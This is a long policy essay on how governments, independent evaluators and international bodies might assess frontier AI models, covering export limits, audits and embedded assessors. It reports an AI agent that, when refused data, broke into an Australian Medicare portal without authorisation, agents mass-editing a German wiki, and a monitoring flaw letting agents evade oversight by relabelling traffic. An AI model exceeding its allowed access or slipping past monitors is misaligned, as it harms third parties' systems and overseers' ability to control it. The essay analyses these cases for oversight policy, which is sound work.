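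The delay a second reviewer adds depends mainly on whether it has to wait for the first. If two governments each need 30 days and start together, they finish in 30 days. If one has to wait for the other, they need 60 days, or the second government tests the model after release. Having the home government go first therefore causes much of the delay that supporters of this approach blame on foreign reviewers.

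A well-prepared institute can also work quickly. AISI spent months building Zero Energy, but it could do that before any particular model arrived. A median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so British testing fit into the schedule of at least one major launch.

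The burden on the developer grows with the number of reviewers, even when they work in parallel. Each reviewer needs secure access, computing power and company engineers who can answer questions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI. A developer can reasonably refuse to host eleven separate evaluations before each launch. That's a reason to keep the list of reviewers short or to have partners share the work, but a short list would still have room for one or two capable allies.

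### What foreign reviewers might want

Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, the primary source for the reported fear that Anthropic's models could end up with Chinese military intelligence. In it, he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that the models would be used by or diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

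The letter is weaker evidence about what officials knew. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. As Mayer Brown explains, one of the regulations he relied on lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end user". He had to claim such a risk to use that power. According to a separate report, a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

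Mayer Brown thinks the fear has some basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but says that using it to justify a licence rule for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The reported parts of the letter contain no accusation against an ally's testers. A spy could still steal a model from them, but a spy could also steal it from the developer. How well outsiders can guard against theft is a separate question.

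But allies have their own interests. AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency that might want to use the model for more than testing. Britain also wants an AI industry. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and a tester with deep access to an American model could learn things that would help such a project. Washington views Europe as a competitor as well as a partner, according to Axios. Developers also worry that the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, could use what it learns in a test against them.

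The home government has mixed motives too. The NSA already uses Mythos, and the agency's director decides which models need review. Trump has favoured government stakes in AI companies, according to RUSI, and a government that owns shares in a developer has a reason to assess its models leniently. Washington may also be deciding which businesses get the best models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of partners. The White House says participation is voluntary. If suspicion of motives disqualified an assessor, it would disqualify the American government as well. Limiting what any government's testers can see and keep makes more sense.

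### What the case rules out

The case is strongest against giving a foreign government a veto over a model's worldwide release, because Americans couldn't remove the officials who held it and each additional veto could add delay. A foreign government could still keep a model out of its own market.

The case for leaving assessment to the home government is much weaker as an argument against letting allies run tests. Concerns about speed and motives justify a short list of testers, limits on their access and the exclusion of rival states, but not the exclusion of AISI, which has tested American models for years with the developers' consent. A head start for the home government is defensible if its length is published and it ends early enough for partners to finish testing before release. Washington could, for example, take the first 10 days of the 30-day review period and let partners start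 on the eleventh. The September request, as reported, had no such limit.

The home government can reasonably keep classified tests secret and withhold working attacks until defenders have had time to patch, but it has little reason to withhold scores and general methods from an ally. The arguments for leaving assessment to the home government also give it little reason to refuse to run a test supplied by a foreign government, which would get only a score, or to avoid warning other countries that a model is dangerous. Prompt warnings also protect the United States, because an attacker who breaks into an unpatched network abroad can use it to reach American ones.

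## The case for including other governments

People who want other governments to help assess a model start from the fact that it can harm people who have no say over its developer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier model built in one country can do harm in another.
2. The home government gives that harm less weight than harm to its own people, or knows less about it.
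3. The affected country could reduce the harm if it knew about the risk in time.
4. The affected country should therefore take part in the risk assessment.

Even if all three premises are true, they support some kinds of participation more strongly than others. If a country only needs to know about a risk in time to respond, a warning may be enough. A right to run tests requires more justification, and a veto over release requires much more.

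### Harm abroad

The British government answered the September request by pointing to risks that cross borders and said that "no country can tackle them alone", Mint reports. Chatham House says countries share risks in areas such as global health, nuclear security and the financial system. These are mostly predictions, but a smaller harm of this kind has already happened in Australia.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It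 found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It also read internal program files and settings and left a small test file there. These details come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

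The damage was small. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle patients' claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. OpenAI told the Australian agency by email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public account, as Anews reports it, listed credentials among the things the model had accessed.

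Other countries besides Australia were affected. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had revealed it. The agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

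So the first premise is true, at least for minor harm. The Australian case also shows that a model can affect a country that has little connection to it. OpenAI wasn't offering the model to anyone in Australia, and the agent went to an Australian server because someone had given it a question about Victoria. But we can't infer much from a few minor accidents about how likely a serious one is.

### Whether the home government overlooks it

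The June executive order and the September request both put the security of American systems first, which is some evidence that the US government gives less weight to harm abroad than to harm at home. This doesn't imply bad faith, since a government is supposed to protect its own people. But the evidence doesn't show that American officials have allowed the release of a model they would have stopped if the harm had been in the United States.

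American reviewers often don't need to care about foreigners to protect them. Hospitals in Ohio and Manchester run much of the same software, so a reviewer who worries only about Ohio will still catch many of the dangers to Manchester. It is more plausible that American reviewers would neglect dangers that Americans largely escape, such as attacks on equipment that American utilities don't use, or on countries that take months to install a patch Americans install in a day.

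The Medicare case only partly supports the claim that the home government knows less about foreign harm. An American reviewer would probably not have known about an ageing statistics portal in Canberra, but the Australians didn't know that it was vulnerable either. Their systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI, in San Francisco, had the information about it, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

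Local knowledge became useful once the email arrived. Testers at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the flaw, and the agency's executives could judge what would happen if they switched the portal off. Even if an affected government doesn't know where its systems are weak, it usually knows which ones it can do without for a week.

### The incentive problem in numbers

A simple calculation shows when a home government would approve a release that is bad for the world. Let B be the expected benefit of releasing a model, added up over all countries, and H the expected harm. The home state receives a share b of the benefit and a share h of the harm. If it considers only its own people, it releases the model when

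bB > hH.

If releasing a model would bring the world 100 units of benefit and 150 units of harm, and the home state would get 60% of the benefit and 30% of the harm, the home state would gain 60 and lose 45. It would therefore release the model, leaving the world as a whole 50 worse off. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

Dividing both sides of the condition by hB gives H/B < b/h. In the example b/h is 2, so the home state will release any model whose total harm is less than twice its total benefit. If b equals h, the home state releases the model exactly when its total benefit to the world exceeds its total harm.

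Much of the harm from a model can fall abroad without distorting the home government's decision about whether to release it. A country that receives a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm has the same reason to release or hold back as the world as a whole. The decision is skewed towards release if the home country's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. This is plausibly true of the United States, but far from certain. It collects most of the developers' profits and gets the models first for its own defence, but it also has an enormous number of connected systems that attackers could target.

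The calculation leaves out much. The developer usually decides whether to release a model, and its shares differ from its government's. Governments also care somewhat about their allies and their reputation, which reduces the distortion.

### Why a foreign veto errs the other way

Now suppose a foreign state can block the release of a better model, with B = 150 and H = 100. If the state receives 5% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, it would gain 7.5 from the release and lose 20, so it would block a release with a net benefit of 50 to the world. With those shares, it would approve a model only if the total benefit were more than four times the total harm.

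The same holds for other numbers, because countries' shares of the benefit add up to one, and so do their shares of the harm. If the home state receives a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, at least one other state must receive a smaller share of the benefit than of the harm. Giving that state a veto replaces a reviewer that is too lenient with one that is too strict. If many states have a veto, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to harm decides for everybody.

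A defender of vetoes could reply that a veto would rightly have stopped the release in the first example, since the rest of the world would gain 40 from it and lose 105. A state with a veto could also drop its objection in return for stronger safeguards or help with patching, which might leave both sides better off. I think this reply has some force when there are two or three parties. With thirty, each has a reason to hold out for a better deal, and a developer with a launch date can't negotiate with all of them.

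Warnings carry less risk. In the first model, countries other than the home state suffer 105 of the 150 in harm. If a warning lets them prepare and cuts their harm in half, to 52.5, total harm falls to 97.5, slightly less than the benefit of 100. The home state releases the model with or without the warning, so the warning helps without changing the home state's decision.

Testing rights help in a different way, by correcting the estimate of H. In that example, the home state would hold the model back if it believed H was above 200, because its own share of the harm would then exceed 60. If foreign testers showed that H was 250, it would stop the release out of self-interest. But if they showed that H was 180 when everyone had thought it was 120, the home state would still release the model, although the world would lose 80. Testing can correct a home government's mistake about the risk,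 but it doesn't help when the government understands the risk and goes ahead because others will bear most of it. In that case, affected countries can only try persuasion and impose whatever restrictions they can at home.

A veto that covers only a country's own market would not block access elsewhere, but it would not have protected Australia, because the model that entered the Medicare portal wasn't on the market anywhere.

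### What earlier inclusion would have changed in Australia

The documents that Information Age describes make it possible to work out where the time went:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
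| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Including Australia in pre-deployment testing would probably have changed very little. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the models reached the government websites "during internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. There was no launch to review, and testers who receive models a few weeks before release would have received this one too late.

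Outside testers could have helped only if they had been involved before OpenAI gave the model access to the internet. They might have noticed that it looked for a way around when a website refused it, and asked for tighter limits on its network access. OpenAI added such limits after the incident, along with more monitoring. But an American tester could have asked for them just as well as an Australian one. The incident supports assessing models before internal use, which is a different reform from including more governments in the assessments.

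A duty to notify would have helped more. It could have removed most of the 29 days after OpenAI documented what had happened, though only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that. If the law had given OpenAI three days to notify, for example, the email would have arrived by 15 August, and at the same pace of response the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September.

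Anyone else who found the flaw during those weeks could have exploited it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even a three-day limit is slow compared with ten hours.

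A deadline alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep, then spent several days checking whether the flaw was real. High-level contact did not make up for the lack of a proper channel, since the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to send partial information sooner.

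The law would also have to define what a company must report. OpenAI treated the German wiki episode as a research finding about model behaviour and kept it quiet, but it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. In both cases its agents had interfered with other people's websites. If the law covers only "security incidents" and the company decides what counts as one, an affected country may still not be told.

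Australia's government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting that would include "misaligned behaviour", which would cover something like the wiki episode. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). None of this creates a duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

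The Australian government also wants a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models by the country's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has concluded from the incident that it needs both notification and testing, but the incident supports the case for notification much better. Notification may also be easier to get. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify Australia within days.

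### Whether a warning is enough

The Australian government has itself supplied one of the better arguments against broader participation. It tells its agencies to fix the basics first and that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, tells organisations to patch faster and accept that online services will sometimes go down briefly as a result. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* likewise recommends replacing or isolating old systems, and the Medicare portal was one such system.

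*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes a broader version of the point. It warns that disputes over who gets a model could draw money and attention away from defences that would work against any model. Australia has already shown that a government can act on findings made elsewhere without having to assess the model behind them. In October, several of its websites went down for urgent patching after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

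This seems right about most of what an affected country has to do, but general advice leaves it with a very long list of tasks. An agency with hundreds of old systems can't replace them all this year, and an assessment that shows what a new model can break into would help it choose where to start. The agency also has to decide how far to trust a warning. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia went through its own logs to check that the agent had done only what the company reported. That was sensible, because OpenAI's later account differed on credentials. Records of what the agent did would have let Services Australia check more quickly, so a duty to notify would be more useful if it covered those records as well as the warning.

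Chatham House goes further and argues for keeping foreign safety institutes involved in testing. It says that shutting them out weakens the evidence countries would have to rely on in a shared emergency, and does nothing to prepare the United States for, say, a global financial crash caused by AI. This argument appeals to American self-interest, which may persuade Washington more than an appeal to fairness. Its strength depends on whether foreign testers find things that American ones miss.

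### Which states count as affected

The governments at the G7 talks in June spoke of "trusted partners". RUSI objects that this is a political label, not a level of access, and wants published criteria for earning it. Those criteria may not include a country's exposure to harm. According to Axios, the White House now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. The Emirati official who asked for a role in controlling these models also spoke about partners, not everyone at risk.

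If every government whose country is exposed to a model's risks should help assess them, the list is very long. Before June, nobody could have predicted that this model would affect Australia rather than almost any other country with computers on the internet. The affected country is much easier to identify after an incident, because it is the one whose systems the agent entered.

I would therefore give some states more information and testing access than others. Every state should hear about an incident on its own territory, whether or not it is an ally. Nearly every state should also get general warnings about what a new model can do, although it is harder to say how much detail rival states should receive. Fewer countries can have testing rights, since a developer can't host dozens of teams before each launch.

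Choosing testers by ability tends to leave out the countries with the most at stake. A poor country with old software and few security staff is the least able to act on a warning, and it may suffer a large share of the harm while receiving almost none of the developers' profits. In the calculation above, such a country has the lowest ratio of benefit to harm, so its interests are the furthest from those of the home state.

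Countries without a testing institute could still take part by supplying tests for an institute such as AISI to run, or by sharing a team with their neighbours. Testers given access to an unreleased model could also be required to pass on their main findings to countries that have no testers of their own. At present AISI informs allied governments, which leaves out much of the world.

If such countries have no role in the assessments and don't see the results, many may turn to models they can download and adapt. The Stimson Center says this is already happening across what it calls the global majority, and that Chinese developers supply many of the models. RUSI gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country can test a downloaded model without asking Washington, but it needs people who know how, and countries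 with no testing institute are the least likely to have them.

Receiving a notification takes far less expertise than assessing a model. Having an institute did not help Australia much in September, because the government took nine days to tell the institute about OpenAI's email. A country with no AI experts could do better by naming one office to receive such reports and having someone there to read them, even at night.

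## The case for independent evaluators beside or instead of governments

A country without a testing institute could rely on someone else's. An independent evaluator can contract with a developer, test its model and give the same findings to ten governments, so the developer has to host only one team.

Independent evaluators can also publish their findings, which governments often don't. The earlier testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and did not need their approval to publish it. Any government can use the report to compare the four companies.

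How far a government can rely on an evaluator's findings depends on what the evaluator saw. The evaluator may have tested a copy of the model, audited the whole company or worked inside it.

### Testing a copy of the model

Most outside evaluators test models through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. The developer makes a version of the model available through the API and gives the evaluator a key. The evaluator sends tasks to the model, which runs on the developer's computers, and receives its answers. Some evaluators also get a version without safeguards, or can read the model's reasoning. Evaluators then score the answers, share the results with the developer and publish them if their contract allows it.

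An evaluator who sees a model write a working attack knows that it can, but learns less if the model fails, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have underperformed on purpose. The version people use may also differ from the one tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often change a model's instructions, filters and tools without letting outsiders retest it.

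A foreign government can therefore rely on a warning from such a test much more than on a clean result. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish what it finds, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If SecureBio publishes nothing about a model, a health ministry abroad can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing, didn't test the model or didn't get approval to publish.

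### Auditing the company

An auditor checks a developer's claims about safety and security against non-public evidence, and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still mislead people about the developer. The company might submit its safest model while its staff use a riskier one internally. Or it might protect its public API well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

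Auditors would therefore also look at the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. If nobody can account for a large amount of computing power, for example, the company may have trained a model that the auditors haven't seen.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What auditors get | What they could conclude | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
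|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through an API, and some internal documents | They found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with internal records and staff interviews | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
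| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

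They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

A foreign government could learn from an AAL-2 audit whether a company did what it said it would do, but the company largely sets that standard. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own policy without finding out whether the policy protects a hospital in Manchester. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against. Audit findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that they lapse when the company makes a material change. Before relying on an audit,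 a government should check which version of the system it covered.

A government that suspects the developer of deceiving its auditors would need more than AAL-2. According to the paper, a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 might satisfy such a party, but reaching that level would probably have to involve governments, because they have enforcement powers and national security information, and might also require auditors from several countries. So a distrustful state could not get the assurance it wants from private evaluators alone.

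Governments that trust the developer somewhat more could share an audit cheaply. If ten split the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay $100,000. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but most countries could afford even an audit that cost five times as much.

### Placing assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor has roughly the same access as an employee and usually works in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this access is necessary for judging the risks of models that developers use internally. Those risks depend on what the company's AI agents are allowed to do and how well the company monitors them. An outsider can't see either through an API. An embedded assessor can attack the live monitoring system, read its records and ask the people who built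 it how it works.

METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed that bug within a day.

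In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyse that they gave much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

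Embedded assessors can find out how well safeguards work in practice, but a developer may change those safeguards the following week. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to be embedded continuously and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The assessors would share their findings with a senior employee accountable for the company's response. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board.

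Embedded assessors could have helped in the Medicare case, where pre-deployment testing would have come too late. They might have tested the limits on the model's internet access beforehand, or learned of the breach weeks before OpenAI told Australia.

But they might not have been free to tell anyone in Canberra. Charnock and colleagues suggest that when a company's own oversight fails, assessors should take serious concerns to an appropriate government body named in advance in their agreement. For an American developer, that would probably be an American agency. Foreign governments that want warnings from embedded assessors need an agreement that lets the assessors alert the affected country directly, without waiting for the company's oversight to fail.

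### What developers must do and what they have promised

The EU code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that the rule applies only as far as companies can find qualified assessors, and that, when they were writing, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The rule covers model evaluations, so it does not by itself put auditors or embedded assessors inside a company.

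Illinois has gone further with a law called SB 315. From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because the audit checks compliance rather than the risks of the model itself, a company with a dangerous model could still pass.

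In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's auditor clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". If that summary is accurate, a company could keep the pledge by having an outside evaluator test its model through an API for three weeks.

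Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised more specifically that month that his company would host embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Charnock and colleagues describe only one embedded assessment at OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigation, which took place before Altman's pledge.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

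METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can still publish without the company's approval. SecureBio is in the bottom tier. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

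Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that this is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get rotating teams with decades of examined practice to draw on. Six is not necessarily too few, since the American nuclear regulator may station as few as two resident inspectors at a plant, but a reactor changes far less from month to month than an AI company does.

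Adding many more people would be hard. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50, and thought only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on this kind of assessment. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the accord, it would need 36, which could be more than its whole staff.

### How independent the evaluators are

Philanthropists and developers pay for most of this work. Evaluators paid by the company they assess may be too lenient, and Brundage and colleagues point to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers could pay instead, or regulators could distribute money from a levy on the industry, but there is little evidence about which arrangement works best. The industry also funds research on how to organise outside assessment. For example, Google supported the work by Hurel and colleagues on giving third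 parties secure access.

Changing who pays evaluators would not remove the pressure on them, because they also depend on developers for access. A non-profit that takes no money from Anthropic still needs Anthropic to give it access next year. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But unless the law guarantees access, no evaluator can assess a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

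The developer also generally chooses the evaluator, and can look for a lenient one. Even under SB 315, the company hires its own auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for easy terms, and Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to keep their assessments strictly separate from any consulting. That separation matters more as consulting firms such as Accenture enter the field.

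Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under the October terms, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are good terms, but a developer can still withhold a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

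METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the October announcement suggests, so the two sides may have agreed on the terms earlier. A foreign government reading the report gets METR's judgement but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. It would be better placed if a few of its officials could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement.

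### Whether evaluators can cross borders

Independent evaluators have had little chance to show that they can work across borders more easily than governments can. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, are in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release, and they warn that Chinese data laws could stop foreign auditors from working remotely.

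The June export directive shut out AISI, and it would also have shut out a British non-profit and any foreign employee of an American evaluator. Only a team made up entirely of Americans could legally have kept its access.

The directive, as quoted, restricted access to the models and did not mention sharing findings about them. An American evaluator could therefore be useful to a foreign government that has lost its own access, because it could still test the models and send its report abroad. But the foreign government would depend on people subject to American law, and the US government might restrict what they share as well.

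Governments could reduce this dependence a little by overseeing evaluators together. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would accredit evaluators and inspect their work, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so no single government controlled it. Japan, for example, would have some say over which evaluators were accredited without sending its own team to San Francisco. This might make mutual recognition easier, but it would not override an American export order.

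### What a government has that an evaluator lacks

A foreign government may know about threats that an evaluator doesn't. Britain could, for example, ask METR to run a test based on November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. But METR's embedded team works on Anthropic's hardware, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers log what embedded assessors do. Both are sensible precautions against leaks, but they might also reveal the British test to Anthropic. A government with a secret test would do better to run it through its own institute or find an evaluator with security-cleared staff and a testing environment that the developer can't observe.

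A government can also act on what it learns, as Services Australia did when it took its portal offline. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order a hospital to disconnect an old system or decide how much risk patients should bear. It also doesn't answer to voters, because its duties come mainly from its contract.

Independent evaluators are much better suited to working beside foreign governments than to replacing them. Evaluators can examine a developer's internal practices more closely than AISI can, while governments can supply tests, help pay for the work and protect their own systems when an evaluator finds a danger.

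A government that relied on evaluators alone might also find no one willing to assess the models that worried it most. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have far less money than developers and might reasonably turn down work on the highest-risk systems for fear of being sued. They suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith. Without that protection, an evaluator can refuse to assess a dangerous model even though people in other countries remain exposed to it.

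## The case for a joint international assessment that includes rival states

Governments could also assess a frontier model together, under rules they all accept. The main argument is that a country is more likely to believe a finding that its own people helped produce. That matters most between rivals. China has little reason to trust an American report that an American model is safe, and the reverse is also true, yet a model from either country could do damage in both.

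So far, governments have worked together mainly on how to test models. They have done very little joint testing before release, and apparently none with a rival state.

### What the network of institutes does

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have their own institutes but are not members. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when it began to focus on the science of measuring AI and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share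 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, members tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, and looked at how differences in method changed the results. The network drew lessons about how to run joint tests rather than about the model.

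In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Countries can usefully share this work because few institutes have testers who speak ten languages. In July 2025 the same countries led the third exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

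It isn't clear whether any of these exercises covered an unreleased frontier model. They didn't need to, because AISI describes their purpose as refining good practice. Official accounts of the second and third exercises name nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States, whose companies build most frontier models. However, NIST, a US agency, had published the write-up of the pilot.

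The closest precedent for a joint assessment before release is the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which AISI and CAISI's predecessor conducted together outside the network. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the test as an example of collaboration, meaning working together towards a shared goal instead of pursuing it separately. But the test involved only two close allies and one willing company.

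In 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep logs. Mutual recognition depends on this kind of detail. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who compares them will think the second institute tested a much more dangerous model.

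Members can agree on method without telling each other everything. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold cyber and weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks.

The United Nations has two AI efforts that don't require access to unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues report that the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The UN has since set up such a panel, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy.

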